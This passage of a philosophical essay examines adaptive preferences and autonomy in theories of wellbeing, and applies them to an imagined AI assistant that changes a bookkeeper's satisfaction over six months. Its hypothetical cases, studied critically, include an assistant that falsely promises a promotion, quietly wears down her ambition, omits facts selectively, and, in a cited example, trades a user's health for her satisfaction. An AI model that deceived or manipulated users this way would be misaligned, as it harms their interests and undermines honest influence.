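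The value is her own if she did not resist and would not have resisted, provided that her reflection, real or imagined, is minimally rational and free of self-deception. If a hypnotist gives you a desire to hand over your savings, the desire is not yours, because you would have resisted had you been able to. You would presumably not have resisted the friend with the Handel recording.

Christman first stated these conditions for desires. In his reply to Mele, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), he extended them to values and character traits, which is what Sumner needs. Mele had also noticed that the conditions required a person to have been rational when the desire developed but not to be rational about it now. Christman replied that he wanted to require both.

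Process endorsement is a person's acceptance of how they came to hold a value, once they attend to that process. Hawkins's example of someone who withdraws it is Shakuntala, a character in Deepa Mehta's film *Water*, set in the 1930s. Shakuntala lives in a home for Hindu widows, who have to beg for food and may not remarry. She believes her religion requires this. A young man tells her that the rules exist because they save families the cost of feeding widows. She is shocked, and by the end of the film she asks him to help a seven-year-old widow escape. Learning where her values came from changed them, which no fact about her own comfort had done.

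Christman later revised the test in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, where the main question is whether a person would feel alienated from a value if she considered how she came to have it. He imagines a woman who discovers that she is devoted to a revolutionary movement only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, which she had forgotten. If she would now disown her devotion, it was not autonomous. But a bad history alone doesn't show that a value isn't autonomous, since you can think that your parents were too strict and still be content with how you turned out.

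For Christman, being alienated from a value means feeling bad about it, feeling constricted by it as if by an outside force, and wanting to be rid of it. People who accept their own contradictions with some irony therefore need not count as alienated. He still excludes reflection that has been distorted, for example by drugs, intimidation or an education that severely limits a person's chances to raise questions. People also need only consider their values one at a time, since nobody can inspect their whole character from outside.

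Hawkins says that the revision makes little difference to her argument, but it makes some difference to anyone who wants to use the test. Few people can say whether they would have resisted something when they were nine, but most can say whether they want to be rid of a value now that they know where it came from. The drawback is that the process has already shaped the person answering, and the more thoroughly it changes people, the fewer of them will feel alienated by it afterwards. The original test concerned someone who did not yet have the value and might have objected to things that her later self finds natural.

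In *Autonomous by default*, Quante (2012) also objects that Christman writes sometimes of alienation and sometimes of deep alienation. If only deep alienation rules out autonomy, people can have serious misgivings about a value and still hold it autonomously, but if any alienation does, hardly anyone will be autonomous about much. Quante would rather presume that people's values are their own unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. That seems sensible for everyday purposes, but it leaves open what should count as a reason. A large drop in someone's expectations soon after a persuasive influence began would be a good candidate.

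### Endorsement in the present

Harry Frankfurt had offered a simpler account, in which the history of a desire doesn't matter. People have desires about their own desires. The reluctant smoker in Colburn's example wants a cigarette but wishes she didn't. On Frankfurt's view, the craving is not fully her own because she does not identify with it. A smoker who is glad to be one does identify with his craving, so it is fully his own however he acquired it.

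Frankfurt's test leaves out how people came to hold their values. Imagine two bookkeepers who are now psychologically identical. Both are satisfied with their jobs, think ambition is a mistake, and approve of themselves for thinking so. One reached this view after nursing a friend through a long illness, and the other because somebody wore her down over several months, which she has not noticed. Both hold their values in the same way on Frankfurt's test, but they may not on Christman's, because the second might be horrified to learn what had happened. Most people would want to know this history before deciding whose values these were.

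Frankfurt's account also invites a regress. If a desire is mine because I endorse it, someone can ask what makes the endorsement mine. Frankfurt's answer was wholehearted identification, which Christman objects asks too much of people. Quante replies that Frankfurt meant it as an answer to the regress, not as a description of what ordinary autonomy requires. He also thinks Frankfurt and Christman are closer than Christman suggests, since both rely on how people evaluate themselves and both say that deep inner conflict is incompatible with autonomy. They would agree, for instance, about a bookkeeper who learns exactly how someone wore her down and remains glad that it happened.

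All of this assumes that people learn something about themselves by reflecting, and Christman discusses two reasons to doubt it. One is that reflection can damage what it examines. For example, a woman tells her husband that she has been reconsidering their marriage and has decided to stay, but this does not reassure him. The other is that reflection can be wrong. In Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, Jude breaks into a cold sweat at the thought of his cousin Sue leaving, but on reflection he concludes that he feels only friendly concern for her. He is married to someone else, and his religious upbringing has shaped what he thinks he ought to find.

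Christman's test avoids some of this trouble because the reflection can be hypothetical, so people can be autonomous without actually reconsidering their commitments. According to a review of his 2009 book, *The Politics of Persons*, he does not even require people to be able to give up their deepest commitments. But a hypothetical answer doesn't help someone find out whether a particular person's standards are her own. They would have to ask her, and her answer could be as wrong as Jude's.

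### The trusting daughter

Some people's circumstances and psychology limit what they can see in their own lives. Hawkins calls the difficulty this poses for subjective theories of wellbeing the horizon problem. Her main objection to the historical test is that it would not solve this problem even if everyone reflected perfectly. She returns to the example of the dominated wife and describes her childhood. The wife's parents loved her, but they forbade her to speak to a neighbouring minority whose women were not subservient, and sent her to a school that taught subservience every day and severely punished girls who thought for themselves. Christman and Sumner would both regard this upbringing as oppressive.

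Hawkins argues that the girl might not have resisted even if she had watched the whole process with a clear head. Most readers find it obvious that she should object to one-sided teaching, but only because they already believe in hearing both sides. The girl doesn't yet have that belief, and she trusts her parents, who tell her that the school is good for her and the neighbours are not. Christman assumes that she would resist because she doesn't yet hold the values that would stop her, but Hawkins replies that she doesn't yet hold any values that would make her resist either.

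Christman could say that his later version excludes just this sort of education. But a girl without it must have had some other upbringing, and her reaction to the school depends on what that was. If it taught her to question authority, she will object to the school, but on the basis of a value given to her by the philosopher who imagined her upbringing. If it did not, she will probably trust her parents as before.

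Requiring that an obedient woman also be informed does not solve the problem. By the time she is an adult, the value she places on obedience has passed the test for being her own, so it is one of the standards she uses to judge whatever she learns about other women's lives.

Hawkins then removes the school from the story. The parents believe that women should be subservient, they bring up their daughter in the normal way, and she comes to believe it too. It is hard to find anything wrong with this process that isn't also wrong with how most people learn their parents' religion. A defender of Christman can therefore insist that the woman's values are her own. Hawkins doesn't need to deny this, because she claims only that the woman is a poor judge of what is good for her. Sumner could also accept that the values are the woman's own, since he wanted to respect people's priorities. But he added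 the autonomy condition largely because of Sen's examples, and it would fail to apply to one of them.

### People who think too little of themselves

Celie, the beaten wife in *The Color Purple*, raises a different difficulty. She does not believe that women in general should obey men. She stays at first because she does not know how to leave, and later because her husband's insults have convinced her that she is worthless. By then she may recognise that other women lead better lives without thinking such a life would be better for *her*.

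Accurate information would sometimes help someone like Celie, who is in fact a talented seamstress and capable of being loved. But it can also fail, because a sense of one's own worth is partly a feeling, and feelings can outlast the beliefs that caused them. Hawkins mentions successful people who spend years in therapy because none of their successes makes them think better of themselves.

It is also unclear whether Celie's low opinion of herself fails Christman's test. Before she married, she might have resisted that opinion if she had understood what her husband's insults would do to her. But her stepfather had been abusing her since she was a child, so she may not have thought she deserved better even then. Sumner's conditions also have less satisfaction to discount in her case, since she desperately wants her husband to stop beating her. If she rated her life at 3 when 1 would be more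 accurate, she would be overestimating it badly without being satisfied at all.

Hawkins's other example is Quoyle, from E. Annie Proulx's novel *The Shipping News*. He adores his wife, Petal Bear, who steals from him, insults him and disappears for weeks with her lovers. In the novel his family treated him cruelly, but in Hawkins's version he is instead born unusually sensitive to rejection, a trait that psychiatrists recognise and that falls within the normal range. His parents admire good-looking, assertive people, and disapproval hurts him so much that he adopts their ideal. He is awkward and shy, so he fails to live up to it, is hurt again, and ends up despising himself.

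Nobody indoctrinated or exploited this Quoyle, and a tougher child might have grown up in the same house unharmed. Since his own temperament does much to explain his low opinion of himself, it is hard to call that opinion foreign to him. He may also know all the relevant facts and have no mental illness. Hawkins concludes that someone can meet every condition subjectivists usually impose and still be a bad judge of his own life.

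A subjectivist could add a requirement that people have enough self-esteem. But people usually judge how much is enough by looking at someone's choices. Quoyle seems to have too little self-esteem *because* he stays with Petal Bear. Setting the level therefore requires a prior idea of which choices are good for people, which subjectivists hoped to do without. Hawkins also doubts that the self-esteem requirement would be as widely accepted as information and rationality, which almost everyone already agrees improve their judgment.

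Celie recovers after watching her stepson's wife stand up for herself and later becoming close to her husband's mistress, who does the same. Quoyle recovers after moving to Newfoundland with an aunt, making friends and discovering that he can write a newspaper column. Neither gets better by examining the history of their values. If someone had explained that history to them a year earlier and asked whether they accepted it, their answers might have been misleading.

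### Too subjective or not subjective enough

The trusting daughter gives some support to Greg Bognar's charge, in *Authentic Happiness*, that Sumner ends up with an extreme rather than a moderate subjectivism. Sumner lets people judge their own lives. If he follows Christman, they also judge whether anyone has manipulated them, and they may use standards they got from the manipulator. Only the person's own attitudes constrain the result at any stage.

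A critic could also accuse Sumner of the opposite fault, treating autonomy as an objective good under another name. Many people distrust autonomy as an ideal, especially outside liberal societies. Hawkins replies that Sumner doesn't require people to be independent or defy convention, only to hold values that are their own, and obedience can be one of those values. This defence works as long as the person's own reaction decides whether her values are her own. It would fail if Sumner repaired his test by requiring an open-minded education.

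Neera Badhwar thinks Sumner should stop trying to stay neutral. In *Happiness*, she objects that his conception allows "even paradigmatically inauthentic people to count as authentic". In her own conception, authenticity depends on a person's attitudes in the important areas of life, and she regards it as an objective standard for a worthwhile life. Bognar also finds Sumner's conditions too permissive, but Badhwar goes on to say what a stricter standard would be.

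Badhwar, in *Objectivity and Subjectivity in Theories of Well-being*, requires two traits in addition to happiness. She defines autonomy as a disposition to think for yourself about important matters, and reality-orientation as a disposition to seek the truth about them and live accordingly. The traits resemble Sumner's two conditions, but they apply to a person's character rather than her satisfaction. This changes the verdict on the daughter. It no longer matters whether she would have objected to her upbringing, because she has never thought for herself about what a wife should do.

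Sumner argues that no objective standard of wellbeing is possible. He objects that requiring a life to really be good for the person is circular. Badhwar replies that it is no more circular than using weights to weigh potatoes, as long as we can say something informative about what the standard is. Sumner also objects to using virtue or excellence as the standard, because an admirable person can be miserable. Badhwar replies that this only shows that virtue isn't sufficient for wellbeing, and that it could still be necessary.

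Badhwar's replies succeed as far as they go, but they don't show that thinking for yourself is necessary. Many contented people have taken their most important beliefs on trust from a church or a parent. Badhwar would say they are happy but lack the highest good a person can have. A subjectivist will ask why these people should care about lacking it if they don't already. She does at least avoid the problem of Ira, who kept up friendships he got nothing out of, because on her view good things benefit people only if they enjoy or value them. But she also thinks that people who live by bad values lack wellbeing, even if they thoroughly enjoy doing so.

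### Whether adaptation is what goes wrong

These arguments all begin from examples of adaptive preferences. Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, takes no view on whether the usual examples are problematic, but argues that if they are, it cannot be because the preferences are adaptive.

Ordinary cases support him. A runner who ruins her knee and comes to love swimming has adapted her preferences to her circumstances, and nobody thinks she should regret it. Bruckner argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. Conversely, a wealthy woman with every opportunity might decide, after reading a book, that wives ought to eat last. Her preference would not be an adaptation to anything, but she would be as hungry as Sen's housewife. The hunger, and any deception or injustice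 that led to it, seem to matter more than the adaptation. However, *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021), which responds to Dorsey with its own account, describes many competing replacement explanations and no consensus among philosophers.

Dorsey seems right that adaptation is not a fault in itself, but it can be evidence of one. If someone's standards fall soon after her opportunities do, that is a reason to find out why, though in the runner's case the inquiry would find nothing wrong.

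Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that a preference formed in a bad way need not stay bad for the person who has it. The same adaptive preference can be bad for someone as judged at one time in her life and good as judged at another. The argument relies on transformative experiences, which change what a person cares about. Suppose a young woman could go to college but marries into a strict household. At eighteen, college would have been better for her. At fifty, with her days full of grandchildren and religious observance, she might get very little from the life she missed, and the one she has may now be better for her than any alternative. Terlazzo argues that such a change is possible on all of the most widely defended accounts of wellbeing.

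That is a humane conclusion about the woman of fifty, but it would also suit a manipulator. Anyone who changed a person's values thoroughly enough could point out that she was now better off with the life that matched them. We therefore have to judge the influence from the standpoint she had before her values changed. Terlazzo's distinction lets us say that the bookkeeper's new contentment may be worth preserving now, even though talking her into it was bad for her.

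### What each way out costs

Philosophers call an account of autonomy procedural if it depends only on how people come to hold their values or how they would reflect on them. A substantive account adds requirements about what people value or about their circumstances. A self-esteem requirement is substantive. Its drawback, as the case of Quoyle showed, is that someone has to decide which choices are good before they can say how much self-esteem is enough.

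Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, looks for a less intrusive requirement. It concerns the options open to a person and leaves her free to prefer whichever she likes. If a wife could really leave but prefers to stay, her preference deserves respect, even if other people find it strange. The aim is to criticise injustice without disrespecting those who live under it. This is still a problem for a subjectivist, because somebody must decide which options are adequate, and that decision cannot be left entirely to a woman who thinks she needs none. The options may also come too late, since a daughter who first gets a real chance to leave at thirty will evaluate it by the standards she learned at six.

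A philosopher who admitted some objective goods could say directly that subservience is bad for the wife. Subjectivists would then have lost the argument, and would have to explain to people like the struggling artist why their own priorities do not settle the matter. But much of what is troubling about the wife's life is that she feels hungry, tired and sad. The case of the burning dog already gave subjectivists a reason to count unpleasant experience separately from whole-life satisfaction. If they do, they can say that her life goes badly in important respects without deciding whose values she has. The life of an equally subservient wife who was healthy and cheerful would be much harder to criticise on these grounds, though that is not obviously a mistake.

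Hawkins proposes a different change. She keeps the idea that a life cannot be good for someone who does not find it good while living it, but drops the idea that a bad life must be recognisable as bad to the person living it. The dominated wife would appreciate a healthier life if she were living it and had the values that go with it. Hawkins thinks this is enough to make that life better for her, even though nobody can persuade her of it now.

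Almost any life, including a subservient one, would look good to someone with the right values for it. The bookkeeper's second assistant could say that the bookkeeper does appreciate her undemanding job, now that she has stopped wanting a better one. Hawkins answers this problem in the wife's case by saying that the wife's present values prevent her from appreciating how bad acute suffering is. But the bookkeeper is only a little bored and underpaid, not suffering acutely, so this answer gives no reason to prefer her old values to her new ones.

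A subjectivist who keeps the procedural test has to accept that the trusting daughter's values may be her own. Colburn suggests improving the test by counting a preference as inauthentic if its true explanation has to stay hidden from the person who holds it. The fox can go on despising grapes only while he doesn't notice that he despises them because they are out of reach. This doesn't require guessing what the fox would have resisted. But it doesn't help with the daughter, who knows that her parents taught her to obey. Colburn accepts that the best theory of authenticity will have some unattractive implications.

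The procedural test works better for the bookkeeper than for the daughter. The daughter had hardly any values of her own before her upbringing began, so there is no settled answer to what she would have resisted. The bookkeeper was an adult who wanted to retrain, and had said so, before the assistant told her that wanting more makes people miserable. It therefore makes sense to ask whether she would have objected at that point if she had seen how the next six months of conversation would change her mind. She might well have, but she might also have trusted the assistant as completely as the daughter trusted her parents, in which case Christman's test would count her lowered standards as her own.

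## Telling help from induced contentment in a conversation

The assistant that soothed the bookkeeper told her that her employer valued her and taught her that wanting more makes people miserable. An assistant could do either without the other, or make someone content with a job in gentler ways. Keeping her rating fixed while changing only the influence helps show what Sumner's conditions rule out.

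Suppose that she is unhappy at work and rates her life at 5, talks to an assistant for six months, and then rates her life at 7. The assistant might have done any of six things:

- It helped her find a better job at another firm.
- It told her, falsely, that her employer was planning to promote her.
- It told her nothing false, but whenever she complained it remarked that most jobs are dull and that sensible people don't look to work for fulfilment. After some weeks she agreed.
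- It pointed out, as a therapist might, that she always compared her job with her sister's. It explained that judging the job by her own needs might make her less unhappy, and also less keen to leave, and asked whether she wanted to try. She did.
- It chatted with her every evening about films and her garden. They never discussed work, but she went to bed in a better mood.
- It answered her questions about her job with true facts, such as the good pension and the low staff turnover. It left out that other firms pay a third more.

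| What the assistant did | Is her satisfaction informed? | Are the standards her own? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped her change jobs | Yes. Learning more would not lower her rating. | Yes. She judges the new job as she judged the old one. | Help |
| Reassured her falsely | No. She would go back to 5 if she knew the truth. | Yes. She still wants a promotion. | Induced contentment |
| Taught her to expect little | Yes, if she has no false beliefs about her prospects. | Yes, if her present attitude decides. Probably not, if her earlier self would have resisted. | Depends on the autonomy test |
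| Offered an open reframing | Yes. She knew what the exercise might do to her. | Yes on Christman's test. No, if only her old standards count. | Help on most versions |
| Kept her company | Yes, unless the cause of her good mood is a relevant fact. | Yes. Her standards have not changed. | Passes by default |
| Told her selected truths | Yes on the false-belief reading. No on the stability reading. | Yes. She still cares about pay. | Depends on the information test |

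The new job and the false promise are the easy cases. Sumner counts only the rating she would give if informed, so on his view the promise has done her no good.

Whether her satisfaction is informed also depends on luck. If her new firm is close to bankruptcy and no one outside it knows, her satisfaction is uninformed, but the assistant did not cause that and still helped her. If the assistant invented the promotion but her employer happened to be planning one, her satisfaction is informed, even though the assistant had no grounds for what it told her.

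### Expecting less from a job

Sumner describes happiness, in a phrase that Hawkins quotes, as judging that life measures up to "your standards or expectations". The discouraging remarks could have affected either. If the bookkeeper now predicts that she will never find interesting work, that is a checkable belief about the job market, and if it is false, the information condition applies after all. But she may instead have stopped demanding interesting work, and facts about the job market are not relevant to that change.

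As discussed in an earlier section, the feeling of fulfilment partly protects Sumner's account from the problem of people who simply declare their lives superb. It doesn't help here because, as Hawkins points out, feelings contain their own assessments, including a sense of what a person can reasonably expect. Someone who expects little can therefore sincerely feel fulfilled by little.

Write V for her standards at the beginning and V′ for her standards six months later. If she knew every relevant fact about her job, her ratings would be

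S(K*, V) = 5 and S(K*, V′) = 7.

The information condition uses the standards she has now, so she passes. But the open reframing produces the same two numbers as the discouraging remarks. They differ in how she got from V to V′, which her ratings don't show. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) makes a related point formally, showing that one mathematical structure can fit both welcome and unwelcome influence.

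They also give an example that closely resembles the discouraging assistant. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat better, and to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. The developer trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing people's worries about their health works better than encouraging them to eat well. So it soothes Alice's worries and helps her order fast food. She ends up truly satisfied and approves of what it did, though this would have horrified her at the outset.

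If Alice's standards count as her own whenever her final opinion is that they are, she passes the test, and so does any user whose assistant has shaped their opinions thoroughly enough. Christman's original test is better because it depends on whether she would have resisted the way her standards were formed, but a user as trusting as Hawkins's obedient daughter would pass that too.

Relying only on a person's earlier standards would lead to the opposite mistake. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained to please its user, Charlie, by the standards he held when training began. Charlie approved of his unhealthy patterns of thought at the time, so the chatbot encourages them, even though he would otherwise have come to question them. The same rule would forbid a therapist from ever changing a client's standards, even if the client later welcomed the change.

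A better rule is to ask the earlier person about the *process*. When the bookkeeper agreed to the reframing, she did not yet hold the new standards, and she might have been sorry to learn she would stay in her job. But she knew this could happen and still wanted to try. By contrast, nobody told her where the discouraging remarks were leading, and each was too small to be worth resisting.

People's standards also drift when nobody is trying to influence them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in several sessions spread over up to two weeks. When the same pair of patients came up again, people changed their answers about 6–20% of the time on average. Some had begun to take fewer factors into account, while others seemed to be answering partly at random. Keswani and colleagues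 want AI developers to respect changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or inattention. Similarly, if the bookkeeper no longer takes pay into account, she may have thought about it and found that she doesn't need more money, or she may be worn out by wanting it.

### Therapy and Stoicism

Many people lower their expectations on purpose, with expert help, and are glad they did. If the autonomy condition counted all of them as victims of induced contentment, that would be a good reason to reject the condition.

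In acceptance and commitment therapy, clients learn to let painful thoughts and feelings come and go without fighting them, and to act on their values anyway. They give up the expectation that they must feel calm or confident first, but they can keep their ambitions. A bookkeeper in this therapy might well apply for jobs while still dreading the interviews, so the therapy is a poor precedent for an assistant that talks her out of applying.

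Stoicism is a closer match. Epictetus, a former slave who taught philosophy, told his pupils to distinguish what is up to them, such as their judgments and desires, from what is not, such as property and reputation. He advised them to start small, by reminding themselves that a jug they were fond of was only a jug, so that they would not be upset when it broke. A successful pupil demands far less of the world than the discouraged bookkeeper does. But the pupil came to Epictetus to learn this, and could argue with him or leave. The pupil's contentment easily passes Christman's test, as it should.

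The Stoics would deny that they were lowering anyone's standards. They thought it a mistake to regard money or status as good, so in their view a convert to Stoicism has corrected a false belief. If they were right, no fully informed person could mind being underpaid, and the information condition alone would decide whether a convert's contentment was authentic. Sumner cannot accept this, because he lets people decide for themselves what matters in their lives.

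The reason for offering such teaching can matter as much as its content. If the bookkeeper's employer refused to raise anyone's pay but offered a free course in Stoicism, she might enjoy the course and still feel differently about it after discovering that her employer chose it because it was cheaper than a raise. Shakuntala had a similar shock when she heard that the rules for Hindu widows saved their families the cost of food. The same problem can arise with the open reframing, which the bookkeeper agreed to because she thought the assistant was offering it for her benefit. If the developer had trained the assistant to offer reframing because it found that this raises satisfaction scores more cheaply than a job search does, she would need to know that before anyone could say that she endorsed the process.

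### Selected facts and pleasant evenings

The selected facts mislead her only by omission, and every answer omits something. Defenders of nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented that steer people without forcing them, argue similarly. A surgeon has to mention either a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate first, so they think the surgeon may as well choose the order that helps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) replies that a man on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes so that the rival misses his interview.

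On the stability reading, an omission matters if the missing fact would change her rating. An assistant can therefore follow a workable rule of putting first whatever is most likely to change her mind in either direction. An answer about whether to stay should include what other firms pay, but not the year her employer's firm was founded. The false-belief reading provides no such rule, so it is the weaker test for conversations.

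The evening chats are harder to assess because they change neither her beliefs about her job nor her standards. Her satisfaction passes both conditions because there is nothing for them to test. One could defend this result on the grounds that pleasant company is a real improvement in a person's life. If she had joined a choir and rated her life 2 points higher, nobody would suspect that her contentment was inauthentic.

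But perhaps the chats have cheered her up, and she looks more kindly on her job only because she is in a good mood when asked about it. The rating then overstates how much has improved. A supporter of the stability reading could include the causes of a rating among the relevant facts. Somebody would then tell her that she had just had a pleasant conversation and ask whether 7 still seemed right. This precaution is sensible, but it extends Sumner's theory, which concerns facts about the parts of her life that matter to her, not how she came to answer a question.

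The information condition does apply in the usual way if she believes that the assistant misses her when she is away, and would be less satisfied if she learned otherwise. The chats might also take up evenings she would have spent looking for another job. That would be bad for her, but she could still be well informed and have her own standards.

### Accounts of manipulation

Theories of manipulation might do better with the versions that Sumner's conditions leave unclear, because they apply to the influence itself, while his conditions apply to the satisfaction it produces. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion, but they have not agreed on what it is.

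One familiar idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. If that means it works the way people imagine subliminal advertising works, none of the six versions counts as manipulation, because the bookkeeper thinks about everything the assistant tells her. A looser definition, covering any influence that works by something other than reasons, might include the evening chats, but it would also include dressing smartly for an interview, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes.

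Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This distinguishes the discouraging remarks from the open reframing better than any comparison of ratings, because she can see each remark but may not notice their effect on her over several weeks. The definition also covers the selected facts, since she cannot see what is missing. Its main weakness is that it leaves out most nagging and guilt-tripping, which are standard examples of manipulation but which people usually notice. It would also leave out an assistant that wore down her ambition while telling her every morning that it meant to.

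Another account is that manipulation is trickery. In Robert Noggle's 1996 version, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for those states. A belief falls short if it is false, and attention falls short if it dwells on what is less relevant to the choice. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account and broad enough to avoid counterexamples that damaged its rivals, but argues that it fails where it matters most.

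The trickery account explains what is wrong with the selected facts, which keep the bookkeeper's attention on her pension when she should also be thinking about her salary. It is less helpful with the discouraging remarks. To say that they made her expectations too low, we need a standard for how much a person *ought* to expect from a job, and subjectivists refuse to set one. Some defenders of the account use the manipulator's own opinion as the standard, so that a manipulator is someone who offers what he himself regards as a bad reason. That avoids the problem when the manipulator is human, but it is unclear whether an assistant has any such opinion.

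Other philosophers treat some manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear she will be upset if her patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced, but takes it to stay on good terms with her. None of the six assistants applies this kind of pressure, but a small change would make one do so. If the evening companion turned cold whenever the bookkeeper mentioned looking for work, she would have to give up company she enjoyed to pursue her ambition.

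Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition can cover all these cases. He thinks influences are more or less manipulative depending on how many typical features they have, such as exploiting a weakness or lacking transparency, with no sharp boundary. He also thinks manipulation is not typically bad. For example, he counts calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means to make a conversation go more smoothly as manipulation, but thinks it is usually harmless. This reasonably describes the evening chats, but on his view, knowing that something is manipulative doesn't help us much in deciding whether to object to it.

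Michael Klenk's account is the most useful for assistants. He holds that a manipulator influences someone by a certain method without caring whether the method reveals reasons for her to think, feel or act as he wishes. This gives a believable answer in each unclear case:

- The discouraging remarks are manipulative if the assistant makes them because they quieten her complaints, whether or not they are wise.
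- The open reframing is not, as long as the assistant suggests it because her comparison with her sister really is a poor guide.
- The selected facts are manipulative if it chose them for their soothing effect and not for their relevance.
- The chats are innocent if they are only chats, but not if the assistant is warm because warmth raises the score she gives her life.

Klenk's account also explains what was wrong with inventing a promotion that turned out to be real. But one cannot always apply the account just by reading the conversation. Two assistants could make the same remark about dull jobs, one because there was good reason to think the remark would help her and the other because such remarks had earned high ratings.

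Calling a computer program careless or manipulative may seem odd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an algorithm that tries many versions of a website and keeps those that make people stay longer. It could end up with features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers say that such a system manipulates people only in a looser sense. Others say the designer was careless, having taken too little trouble to prevent it. The disagreement hardly matters for the bookkeeper, because an assistant trained only on satisfaction scores keeps whatever raises them, whether or not it gives her good reasons.

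### Wronging her and leaving her worse off

Even if an influence was wrong, the satisfaction it produced may not be worth less to her. Suppose the assistant exaggerates how little her boss thinks of her. She applies elsewhere in anger, gets the job and loves it. When she finds out about the exaggeration, she is annoyed but still rates her life at 7 by the standards she has always had. Her satisfaction is authentic even though the assistant manipulated her.

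The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a more serious example of the same kind. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, so Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. He may be justified, but it would still have been better to find another way. Massimo Renzo suggests this is because even a manipulator who wants Tonya to achieve her own goal is not treating her as free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

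Conversely, satisfaction can fail the information condition even when everyone behaves well. If the assistant passes on a respected salary survey in good faith, and the survey is wrong, the bookkeeper may be content with her pay only because she is misinformed.

Sarah Buss argues that people who are being manipulated still make their own choices, and that manipulation is often harmless or even valuable, for instance in courtship. If so, the assistant could have manipulated the bookkeeper without reducing her autonomy. One reply is that a person who has been tricked is less able to achieve the aims she chose for herself. This applies to the false promise, which keeps the bookkeeper waiting for a promotion that will never come, but not to the discouraging remarks, because they changed her aims.

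Keeping the two verdicts apart matters most for the discouraging remarks. If the assistant made them only because they stopped her complaining, it treated her badly, and her later contentment does not excuse it. But if she learns the whole story and sincerely prefers her new outlook, her life may really be going better. The assistant's developer would still owe her an apology, but trying to make her ambitious again would not be a kindness.

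### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act contains a test that resembles parts of both conditions. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits certain manipulative AI practices, and the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* set out four requirements, all of which a case must meet. Somebody must place the system on the market, put it into service or use it. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must have the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it.

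Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines, published on 4 February 2025, are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). The law firm Abreu Advogados, in *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, reports that a July 2026 revision added two prohibitions to Article 5, including one on non-consensual intimate material, that apply from 2 December 2026. The ban on manipulation was already in force.

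For the European Commission, a person makes an informed decision only if she understands her options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system may be affecting her behaviour. The discouraged bookkeeper does not understand the last of these, even if she knows everything about the job market. The Commission also notes that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a person's decision. This is close to the stability reading and would cover the selected facts.

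The manipulation does not have to be intentional, either. The guidelines mention systems that learn manipulative techniques because those techniques succeed during reinforcement learning from human feedback. Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social and economic situation. It too can apply to a therapy chatbot because of the chatbot's effects alone, according to *AI Therapy Under the EU AI Act*, a page on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website. However, a provider has some defence under Article 5(1)(a) if the manipulation was incidental and the provider had taken suitable precautions.

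Openness and consent count in an assistant's favour. The European Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as well as reason but is transparent and leaves people free to decide. It even allows subliminal techniques in a language course if learners know about them and freely agree. The open reframing would be lawful on this basis.

The harm requirement makes the ban much narrower than Sumner's conditions. The European Commission says the ban doesn't cover a companion system designed to be appealing and engaging unless it is reasonably likely to cause serious harm, such as an unhealthy dependency. The Commission also says the ban doesn't cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the benefit to their health outweighs the temporary discomfort. It doesn't mention consent in this example. The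 chatbot could still fail Christman's test, since some smokers who want to stop would resist such a technique if they noticed it.

The false promise of promotion may well not be illegal. It is deceptive, and it may lead the bookkeeper to turn down other jobs. If she earns €30,000 a year and could earn a third more elsewhere, waiting five years would cost her €50,000. The European Commission counts financial loss as a possible harm and gives weight to how long a harm lasts. But it says the prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly because the fines are so high, and a court might not consider a missed raise significant harm.

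If she would have stayed in her job anyway, the ban in Article 5(1)(a) does not apply, because it protects decisions and the promise changed only how she feels about the life she has. Sumner's information condition would still discount the 2 points.

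## Measuring the two conditions in users

For a real user, a researcher would have only her ratings and the transcripts. The researcher would have to work out from these how she would rate her life if she knew the facts, and whether the standards behind her rating were her own. The obvious first step is a disclosure test, extended to cover how the assistant influenced her as well as the facts of her life.

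A single question answered from 0 to 10 is rather unreliable for this purpose. In *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, Lucas (2018) describes people who answered such a question at the start and end of a one-hour interview. Their two answers correlated at only .62, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to the others. This matters little for the average of a large group, but it matters a lot for judging whether one user's rating has dropped from 7 to 6.

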